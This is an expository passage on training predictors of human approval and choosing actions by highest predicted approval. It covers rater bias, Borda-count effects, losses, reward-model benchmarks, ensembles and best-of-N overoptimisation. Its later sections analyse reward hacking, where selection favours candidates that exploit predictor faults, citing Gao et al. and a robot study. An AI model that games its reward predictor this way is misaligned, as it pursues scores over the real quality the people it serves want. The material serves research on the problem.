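People who train machines tend to give more praise than criticism. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, cite a Tetris study by Knox and Stone in which 17 per cent of participants kept praising a program that played terribly. Eggers et al. tested whether an appealing robot gets even more praise. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place, and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. Each person saw the robot with two different faces on a screen, one with large, low-set eyes like a baby's. They watched four recordings with each face, two of successes and two of failures.

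Participants found the baby-like face cuter and gave it 2.65 times as much praise as criticism, compared with 1.71 times for the plainer face. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

Raters' kindness is a problem for the highest-approval rule only when it raises the ratings of some actions more than others, because raising every rating equally leaves their order unchanged. For example, if a home-care assistant apologises after each mistake, raters may rate actions that come with an apology more generously, and the predictor will learn to score those actions higher.

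### What averaging does to scores

When raters disagree, a predictor that outputs one number has to combine their views. If it learns to match scores, its prediction will be near the average score. Raters who feel strongly, or who habitually use the ends of the scale, then have more influence than others. For example, one rater who gives phoning a 5 and reminding a 1 outweighs three raters who give phoning a 3 and reminding a 4.

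If the predictor learns from comparisons, the result is different. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, gives each option a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one option to the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what this method learns when the choices depend on something the predictor cannot see, such as who the rater is. They proved that it ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An option's Borda count is the average, over the other options, of the probability that a rater prefers it:

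B(a) = average over b of P(a is preferred to b)

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight users in ten value an answer without the grant information at 0.6 and an answer with it at 0.5, while the other two value them at 0 and 1. The answer with the information has the higher average value, 0.60 compared with 0.48, but it gets the lower score because eight users in ten prefer the other answer.

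Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone, without information about who made them. If the two low-income users had cared as little as the other eight, for example, the votes would have been the same, but the average would have favoured leaving the information out. The paper also shows that the standard method does recover the order when the raters' deviations from the average are independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution for every option, as random slips might.

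### Where Borda count departs from the majority

Borda count follows the majority when there are two options, but with three or more it can go against both the majority and the average. Suppose five people judge three of the actions for the skipped dose, and that we could measure how good each person thinks each action is.

| Action | Value to each of three people | Value to each of the other two | Average value | Borda count |
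|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone daughter | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| Remind | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.2 |

Phoning has the highest average, and it beats each of the other actions by three votes to two, so its Borda count is 0.6. The reminder gets 0.4 of the votes against phoning, but everyone prefers it to doing nothing. Its Borda count is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, which is the highest, so the assistant reminds the man.

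This result can be defended, because nobody ranks the reminder last, while two people out of five rank phoning last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring consensus options in this way. But it also lists a well-known failing, which is that an option can lose even when a majority prefers it to each of the others.

The outcome also depends on "do nothing", which is no rater's first choice. If raters never saw it, phoning would win by three votes to two. If they saw four slightly different wordings of it, the reminder's count would rise to 0.88 while phoning's stayed at 0.6. The actions the generator tends to produce can therefore affect which actions the predictor learns to score highly, as well as which are available.

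Raters can exploit this too. If two of the three people who favour phoning falsely say they would prefer no action to a reminder, the reminder's count falls to 0.5 and phoning wins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted their answers when they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the Borda result is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a predictor flexible enough to give any option any score. Real predictors learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise from one situation to another.

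*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues. If a single rater labels each pair, the standard method respects majorities and ranks first any option that beats all the others. When every pair has exactly one label, an option that wins all its comparisons has a Borda count of 1, the highest possible. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person, who may not be typical.

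### Keeping the disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that they were answering different questions. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others the less harmful one. The training data didn't record which question each rater had answered. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard predictor scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of prompts. A predictor that output a range, and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of it, did so for 13.4 per cent. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard predictor.

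Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary predictors score disputed pairs almost as decisively as pairs everyone agrees on, even when trained on every rater's answer instead of the majority's. Their version, which also predicts a range, was much better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

Another approach is to train a separate predictor for each rater and then combine the predictors. Ji and Chen did this with their 50 participants. They used each person's predictor to choose the better of two clips, then trained a final predictor on those choices. In the harder games, programs trained this way did better than programs trained on a reward designed by experts.

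Few raters give enough answers to train a whole network on their answers alone. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) therefore uses compact personal models, which rely on the finding that a few shared dimensions can capture most of the variation between people. Developers then choose a voting rule openly, instead of getting Borda count by default. Some rules always elect the option that beats every other one head-to-head, if there is one, some ignore near-duplicates, and some are hard to manipulate. Every rule has drawbacks, so developers have to decide which of these properties matter most.

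Single scores also fail when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose two people in three prefer reminding to phoning, two in three prefer phoning to doing nothing, and two in three prefer doing nothing to reminding. No set of scores can reproduce all three results. Christiano suggested treating the choice as a game in which two players each name an action, and the player whose action people prefer wins. The best strategy in this example is to pick each action a third of the time, because any fixed choice loses to one of the others.

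*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that Nash learning from human feedback, a newer training method, follows this kind of rule, which voting theorists call maximal lotteries. For the five people in the table, the rule would always select phoning the daughter, because phoning beats every other action. The paper proposes a different rule that represents groups in proportion to their size. For the same five people, a proportional rule would select phoning about 60 per cent of the time and reminding about 40 per cent, so the man could not know in advance whether his daughter would hear about a missed pill.

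## Training a network to predict approval

Training an approval predictor requires a loss, a number that grows as the predictor's outputs fit the raters' answers less well. Scores and comparisons need different losses.

### Two losses and one update

If a rater gave action a the score r in situation s, the usual loss is the squared error:

(f(s, a) − r)²

This loss is what pulls the output towards the average when raters disagree.

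For comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(a is preferred to b) = σ(f(s, a) − f(s, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, equals 0.5 when the gap is zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. If the rater preferred a, the loss is

−log σ(f(s, a) − f(s, b))

This is close to zero if the predictor gave the rater's choice a high probability, and large if it gave that choice a low probability.

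Suppose a barely trained predictor outputs 0.40 for reminding the man about his skipped dose and 0.60 for phoning his daughter. A rater gives the reminder 5 out of 5 and the call 4, which become 1 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training moves each output in the direction that reduces the loss, by the slope of the loss times a constant called the learning rate, here 0.25. (This treats the two outputs as numbers that developers can adjust directly.)

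With squared error, the slope is 2(f − r), or −1.2 for the reminder and −0.3 for the call, so their outputs rise by 0.30 and 0.075. With the comparison loss, the predictor had given the rater's choice a probability of σ(−0.2) = 0.45. The slopes for the two outputs have opposite signs and the same size, 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so the reminder's output rises by about 0.14 and the call's falls by the same amount.

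| Rater's answer | Remind | Phone daughter | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.40 | 0.60 | | |
| Scores of 1 and 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.383 | 0.096 |
| "Reminding is better" | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.798 | 0.656 |

Either step puts the two actions in the rater's order. If training continued on the scores, the outputs would settle at 1 and 0.75. If it continued on the single comparison, the gap would keep widening by smaller and smaller amounts, because a wider gap always makes the rater's choice more probable. When raters disagree, the gap stops widening at a finite value. If four raters in five prefer the reminder, the loss is lowest when the gap is log 4, or about 1.39, since σ(1.39) = 0.8.

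In a real network, developers can change only the weights, which all outputs share. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of features, η·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the features of the action in its situation and η lists their weights. Liu and colleagues point out that training on comparisons is then logistic regression on the difference φ(s, a) − φ(s, b). A feature that both actions share cancels out, so its weight does not change. Reminding and phoning both involve telling someone about the missed dose, so comparing them leaves the weight on telling someone unchanged but raises the weight on speaking to the man himself. The predictor will then also give a higher score to leaving him a note, an action that no rater has seen.

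### Why comparisons leave the zero point open

Comparisons determine only the difference between two actions' scores, because adding 10 to both changes neither the difference nor the loss. Raters compare actions within one situation at a time, so the added constant can differ from one situation to another. An action that scores 2.3 in one situation is therefore not necessarily better than an action that scores 1.1 in another.

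The highest-approval rule still works with a predictor trained on comparisons, because the rule compares candidates for the same situation. But the predictor's scores don't show when a system should refuse to act. If the only candidates are hiding the pill and doubling tomorrow's dose, the system should refuse both. The predictor might score them 0.9 and −0.9, or 100.9 and 99.1, and both pairs of scores fit the data equally well. Developers need other data to decide what score is high enough to act on.

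Developers could collect some ratings and also have raters compare candidate actions with a fixed alternative, such as handing the decision to a human carer. If the score of that alternative were set to zero, a positive score would mean that most raters would prefer the assistant to take the action rather than hand over the decision.

### Deep TAMER

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum of features with a deep neural network that worked from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the maximum score is 270. Earlier deep reinforcement learning programs, which learned from the game score alone, had scored only 35 to 70, even after days of training.

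The program acts about 20 times a second, choosing between moving up, moving down, bowling and doing nothing. Its input is the last two screens, which together contain 51,200 numbers. A network could not learn to interpret so many numbers from a few minutes of key presses, so Warnell and colleagues trained the image-processing part beforehand, without human feedback. They used screens from random play to train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses each input and a decoder network that learns to reconstruct it. The encoder compressed the two screens to 100 numbers. They then froze it and used human feedback to train only a small added network, with two layers of 16 units and one output per action.

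Feedback arrives late, and the program has to work out which actions it refers to. The loss for an action a and a feedback signal h is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where Ĥ is the predicted feedback and w is the probability that the trainer meant h for that action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. Actions outside that window have a weight of zero. At 20 actions a second, each key press therefore counts as a rating of about 76 consecutive actions.

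An alternative assumption that gave less weight to the longer delays worked less well. Trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell, so their feedback was partly a judgement of the result and usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered.

Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 time steps, or roughly 1,000 in a session. The program learned from each signal immediately, then stored it with the actions it might refer to. Every ten steps, it trained again on a random sample of this stored data. At every step, it chose the action with the highest predicted approval.

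Nine people each played two games of Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new program for 15 minutes. On average, the programs overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine programs beat their trainers, and the other three matched them. The programs also beat the previous best program for this game, which had learned from human demonstrations.

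Programs trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful in the same time. Warnell and colleagues think its linear model was probably the reason. But Deep TAMER also had the pre-trained encoder and the stored feedback, and the researchers did not test how much each contributed. They tested only one game, which has four possible actions.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, considered trainers who give up partway through. Their program learned predicted approval Ĥ and the long-run game reward Q separately, and took the action that maximised

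α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

In two small navigation games with simulated trainers, combining approval with the game's own reward led to faster learning than using either alone. The weight on approval, α_h, shrank towards zero, so approval guided only the early learning and the game's reward determined the final behaviour. Feedback could do more harm than good if a program ignored the delay in feedback and assumed each signal referred to its latest action.

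### Which actions count as similar

A predictor scores an unrated action based on the ratings of similar actions, so its accuracy depends on which actions it treats as similar. "Put the pill beside his food" and "put the pill in his food" differ by one word, but people would judge them very differently.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether a program makes fewer immoral choices when its measure of similarity between actions is closer to people's. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Refuse to pay a taxi after it gives you a ride to work". Twenty people rated how ethical each action was from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Between them, another 200 people judged how similar the two actions were in each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

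The program predicted ratings by kernel regression, which is simpler than a neural network. Its prediction for an action is

f(a) = α₁k(a, a₁) + α₂k(a, a₂) + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions it has tried, k is the similarity between two actions, and the program fits the weights α to the ratings it has received. The similarities stay fixed throughout, so the researchers could swap one set for another and see what changed.

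In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of ten actions drawn from 25 of the 50, and received that action's average rating plus a little random noise. The researchers counted a choice as bad if the action's average rating was below 50. They then stopped the learning and had the program choose among the other 25 actions, which it had never tried.

With the human similarity judgements, the program made about 38 bad choices while learning and 18 on the new actions. With similarities based only on the length of each description, it made 594 and 438.

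The researchers also took similarities from 20 language models, including 16 that turn text into lists of numbers called embeddings. None matched the human judgements very closely, with correlations ranging from 0.06 to 0.40. The table shows how strongly human-like similarities were associated with better choices in these tests and in an earlier simulation.

| Source of similarities | Correlation with average rating of choices | Correlation with number of bad choices |
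|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.71 | −0.75 |
| Language models, while learning | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Language models, on new actions | 0.63 | −0.69 |

The simulation was bound to show a strong link because its "perfect" similarities came directly from the simulated moral scores and so already contained the answers. The researchers weakened these similarities by replacing some of the scores with random ones.

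The correlation of 0.14 has the wrong sign, since programs with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that these programs chose more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near 0. In their 2023 preprint, they had stopped the learning after 250 rounds, and the correlation with immoral choices was −0.31. The evidence for better choices on new actions is therefore stronger than the evidence for safer learning.

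The program chose actions by Thompson sampling instead of always taking the one with the highest predicted approval. For each action, it randomly drew a rating that was plausible given what it had learned so far, then took the action with the highest draw. Some of its bad choices were therefore experiments with actions it was unsure about. The moral ratings came from only 20 English-speaking internet users in the United States, and all 50 actions came from the "justice" category of an existing dataset.

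In another test, nine chatbot models received the earlier ratings as text and chose actions directly. Most averaged fewer than one bad choice per run. The researchers attributed this to the models' previous training on human preferences.

### Predictors built on language models

Developers now usually start from a pre-trained language model, which already represents descriptions with similar meanings in similar ways. They replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a scoring head that turns the model's internal summary of the situation and action into one number. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, the summary is a list of 4,096 numbers. Developers usually train the whole network along with the head, whereas Warnell and colleagues froze their encoder.

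The starting model can matter more than the number of weights it has. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many predictors in the same way from different models and datasets. On mathematics, predictors built on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-weight Llama models. Combining two preference datasets gave better average results than either dataset alone, whichever model they started from. Developers have typically trained on the data only once, fearing that the network would memorise it, but Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped.

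Some newer predictors write out their reasoning before they give a score. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes one called RM-R1, which writes a list of criteria and then judges the candidates by them. For the skipped dose, the criteria might include when the next dose is due and whether the man would know what he was taking. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) keeps the scoring head. It trains two models together, one that writes an explanation and one that reads it and outputs a number.

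Reasoning about every candidate at every decision takes a lot of compute. The predictor in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) first produces five quick answers in parallel and reasons at length only if they don't agree closely enough. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) similarly combines a fast score with slower reasoning.

Reasoning does not improve every kind of judgement. Malik and colleagues compared Skywork-Reward-V2, the best scoring-head predictor available in mid-2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that reasons before answering. Gemini was better at picking the correct answer to mathematical questions (89.8 per cent against 77.6). Skywork was better at recognising unsafe answers (96.7 per cent against 88.1) and at rejecting answers that missed the point (98.4 per cent against 80.5).

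### Accuracy on unseen comparisons

Developers usually test a predictor on comparisons that were not in its training data. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it puts in the right order, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

RewardBench, a widely used set of such pairs, is now too easy to distinguish good predictors. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that another benchmark, RM-Bench, tests for two faults that RewardBench rarely exposes: missing small differences in content, and preferring a polished style to a correct answer. In its hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more polished style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the results of several predictors:

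| Predictor | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on 40 million pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first predictor scores 94.3 per cent on RewardBench, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, but does worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. A system that used it might choose a bad action because its description was well written. The newer predictors largely avoid this fault, at least in the form that RM-Bench tests.

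The highest-approval rule requires a predictor to identify the best of several candidates, which is harder than ordering a pair. If a predictor ranks the right answer above any one wrong answer 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the right answer above three wrong ones 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of the time. RewardBench 2 therefore offers one right answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 questions, so guessing scores 25 per cent on these. Predictors that did well on the original benchmark typically scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. The best predictor averaged 84.1 per cent, but scored only 66.3 per cent on questions with a precise constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u".

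One part of the benchmark has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good predictor scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the right answers' scores are closer to each other than to those of the wrong answers.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether predictors with higher benchmark accuracy choose better answers. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, and each of 113 predictors selected the answer it rated highest. The correlation between a predictor's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. However, most of these tests used questions whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming problems.

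The link between a predictor's rank on a benchmark and its rank when choosing answers is much weaker for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether predictors can tell what a particular user would like. The correlation between the two ranks was 0.26 for this benchmark and 0.09 for two earlier tests of the same kind.

Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, which is all the highest-approval rule uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also depends on the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate predictor can still train a language model extremely slowly if it gives the model's likely answers nearly equal scores.

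There are now many benchmarks for predictors. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses eight, covering mathematics, programming, safety and other subjects. Most of them contain answers to written questions, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a predictor could judge whether an AI should phone someone's daughter. High accuracy also shows only that the predictor agrees with whoever labelled the test. If the labellers made the same mistakes as the raters, the predictor would score higher by repeating them.

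### Uncertainty from ensembles

A single score does not show whether the predictor was trained on many similar actions or few. Developers usually address this by training several predictors separately, as an ensemble. They use the average of the predictors' scores as the overall score and the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty, u. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), for instance, uses three predictors, each trained on a different random resample of the same comparisons. Their scores tend to be close for actions like those in the data and to differ more for unfamiliar ones.

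Training several large networks is expensive, so *RewardUQ* (2026) compares cheaper methods:

- training several small scoring heads on one frozen language model
- training several sets of small add-on weights inside the model
- scoring an action several times while randomly switching off parts of the network
- using a single head and calculating, from the training data, how uncertain its weights are

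Each method gives a range of f ± βu, where developers choose β. The paper counts a prediction as confident if the ranges for the two actions do not overlap. With scores of 0.82 for reminding and 0.55 for phoning, the prediction is confident if the margin is 0.10 on each side, but not if it is 0.15, because the range for reminding would then start at 0.67 and the range for phoning would end at 0.70.

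No method was best in every test. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for methods that keep it frozen. Such methods did much better on a model already trained to predict preferences than on a general-purpose one. Larger models also gained less than expected, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

The arbitrary zero point can also make predictors seem to disagree when they don't. Suppose three predictors score the reminder 1.2, 4.2 and −1.8, and the phone call 0.7, 3.7 and −2.3. All three put the reminder ahead by 0.5, yet the standard deviation of each action's scores is 3, which suggests great uncertainty. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to (f(s, a) + f(s, b))², which keeps the scores in each pair centred near zero. But this zero is only the midpoint of the pairs the raters saw, so hiding the pill would score above zero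 if raters had compared it only with something worse.

Developers can use an ensemble's uncertainty to decide which actions to send to raters, and a system can take it into account when choosing an action. More ratings will reduce this uncertainty. The ranges that Siththaranjan and colleagues predicted describe disagreement between raters, which more ratings will not resolve.

An ensemble also cannot reveal a mistake that all its members share. If they all learn from the raters who had not read the leaflet and gave "do nothing" 0.30 instead of 0.90, they will all rate it near 0.30, and the standard deviation of their scores will be close to zero.

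## Taking the action with the highest predicted approval

The action with the highest predicted approval is usually overrated, even if the predictor's errors average out to zero. An action can score highest because it is good or because the predictor overestimated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item's value, so the winner pays too much.

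### How overrated the winner is

Let V be a candidate's true quality, f its predicted score and e = f − V the predictor's error. Suppose that across the generator's candidates, V and e are independent and Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Quality and error then contribute equally to the differences between scores, so a candidate that scores f has a true quality of f/2 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which with both means at 0 is

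E[V | f] = f × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

The table shows the averages for different numbers of candidates.

| N | Winner's predicted score | Winner's true quality | True quality if the predictor made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With 16 candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by about 1.25, and with 1,000 by about 2.3. Adding candidates still raises the winner's true quality, because it raises the top score, and true quality is on average half the score. Returns diminish quickly, though. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 takes more than 60 times as many samples but less than doubles the quality.

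In this case, correcting the overestimate would not change which action the system takes, since halving every score leaves the order the same. The correction would matter if the system were designed to take no action when even its best candidate is poor. If developers want it to act only when the expected true quality is at least 1, they have to require a predicted score of at least 2.

### When more candidates make things worse

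The Gaussian case assumes that very large errors are as rare as very good actions, and that the predictor is equally reliable on every kind of action. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault in the predictor and scores 10, though its true quality is 0, which is average. The other candidates still follow the Gaussian case.

| N | Chance that the candidates include an exploit | Winner's average true quality |
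|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.02 |

As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains, whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit depends on how often the generator produces it and how many samples the system draws. When N is small, the exploit hardly matters because the generator seldom produces it, but with 5,000 candidates the system almost always chooses it and does no better than if it had taken its first sample.

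Errors can also take less distinct forms. If they have heavier tails than true quality, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extremely good actions, the highest scores mostly reflect errors. As N grows, the true quality of the chosen action then stalls or falls back towards the average.

Errors also tend to be largest on actions unlike those in the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a predictor trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It learns to score longer answers higher, so selection favours ever longer answers, even past the point where length helps. In the skipped-dose case, raters might have preferred messages to the daughter that explained more. A predictor trained on their ratings could give its highest score to a message several pages long.

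### How far selection moves behaviour

Researchers measure how hard a system selects by its KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which compares its behaviour with the generator's. If π₀(a|s) is again the generator's probability of producing an action, and π_N(a|s) is the probability that best-of-N chooses it, then

KL = average of log(π_N(a|s) / π₀(a|s)), over the actions that best-of-N chooses

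With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 0 means that selection changes nothing.

If no two candidates ever tie, the divergence depends only on N. Let u be the share of the generator's samples that score below a given action. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An action wins only if the other N − 1 candidates all score below it, so selection multiplies its probability by N u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

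KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL in nats | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 10.00 |

Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats to the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound when the generator can repeat an action. For example, if 70 per cent of the samples for the skipped dose are the same reminder, and the predictor scores it highest, a large N makes the assistant give that reminder every time. The divergence then levels off at log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats.

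### Early results with language models

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) showed early on that picking the best of many sampled answers by predicted approval could work well. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to research questions in a text-based web browser and write answers with references. The models first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Raters then compared pairs of the models' answers, and the researchers used about 16,000 of the comparisons to train a predictor of the raters' preferences. For each test question, the largest model wrote 64 answers, and the system gave the one with the highest predicted rating.

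People preferred the selected answers to the same model's unselected answers 68 per cent of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit, where most of the questions came from, 69 per cent of the time. They preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would be expected to reach at most 50 per cent in that comparison.

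Nakano and colleagues also used the predictor to train the model by reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting answers to those of the version without this training only 58 per cent of the time, and combining training with selection was hardly better than selection alone. The researchers suggested several reasons why selection worked better. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more websites and judge what it had found with hindsight. The predictor had also learned mostly from selected answers and answers from models trained by imitation, so it may have been more reliable on those. Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied.

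Gao, Schulman and Hilton, also at OpenAI, then measured the effect of selecting too hard for predicted approval. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a predictor with six billion weights and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, used these to train smaller predictors, and sampled answers from a language model. As they selected harder on a small predictor's score, the gold score first rose and then fell.

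For best-of-N, the average gold score of the winner fitted the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The score is 0 without selection. The constant α describes how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the predictor's errors offset that gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaks at 4 nats, the best N is about 150. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples, so according to this formula quality declines slowly as N increases beyond the peak.

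Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger predictors had a smaller β. A larger generator gave better answers before selection and gained less from it, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning followed a different formula and moved much further from the original model for the same gain, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a newer law that also accounts for how much data the predictor learned from.

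The decline in these experiments came entirely from the gap between the small predictors and the gold one. Gao and colleagues point out that real raters can also be wrong about what they want, which adds a second gap. Disagreement among raters can make quality peak at a much lower N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Dubois and colleagues in which quality fell once N exceeded 16. In that work, 25 per cent of the training labels were noise, about the level of disagreement in real preference data.

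### The same effect in a robot

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on a simulated robot arm. A trained model proposed short sequences of movements. In place of an approval predictor, a physics simulator predicted the next five steps of each sequence and scored them for safety and progress. This let the researchers add known kinds of error to the scoring without changing the robot's actual environment. They either blurred the predicted positions of objects or made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

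Selection with faulty scorers still helped slightly on average. Across 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 49.8 per cent for an accurate scorer. The gap between the faulty and accurate scorers was larger for the share of attempts that broke a safety rule, which fell from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent with the faulty scorers and to 4.5 per cent with the accurate one.

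On some tasks, choosing from more candidates clearly made the results worse. When the robot had to place a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the average predicted score of its chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but the accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In a task with a banana, the share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 40 to 80 per cent when the number of candidates increased from 5 to 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the effect strongly, and each percentage comes from only ten attempts.

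### Good and bad candidates compete at the top

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains when more samples help and when they do harm on problems with right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics. The highest-approval rule succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one. As the number of samples grows, the outcome therefore depends more on the upper tails of the two groups' scores and less on their averages.

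There are four main patterns, which Khalaf and colleagues had also listed in 2025.

| Pattern | Going from one sample to two | Chance of a correct choice as N grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Helps | Approaches 1 |
| Delayed improvement | Hurts | Approaches 1 |
| Overoptimisation | Helps | Approaches 0 |
| Steady decline | Hurts | Approaches 0 |

A second sample helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many samples, the result depends on which group produces more extreme high scores. If both groups' scores are Gaussian, a second sample helps when correct answers have the higher average, but with enough samples the top-scoring answer will almost always come from the group with the larger standard deviation. Overoptimisation therefore occurs when correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more.

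Let μ_c and σ_c be the average and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w those of the incorrect ones. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose the averages differ by 1. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation is larger by 0.5, n* is about 7, but if it is larger by only 0.25, n* is about 3,000. The best number of samples is therefore hard to estimate, because a small error in the standard deviations changes it enormously.

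Yano and colleagues still turned the formula into a test for oversampling that can be run without knowing which answers are correct. After at least 32 samples, the system fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher average as the scores of correct answers. If the curve with the lower average is wider, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of samples already drawn, the system stops sampling and takes the best candidate so far.

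They checked the assumption on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. Correct answers had the higher average score in about 89 per cent of cases. In about 71 per cent of cases, correct answers had the higher average but the scores of incorrect answers varied more. Under the Gaussian theory, quality eventually collapses in those cases, but this can happen at an N far too large to use in practice. For the four predictors with detailed figures in the paper, average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 samples.

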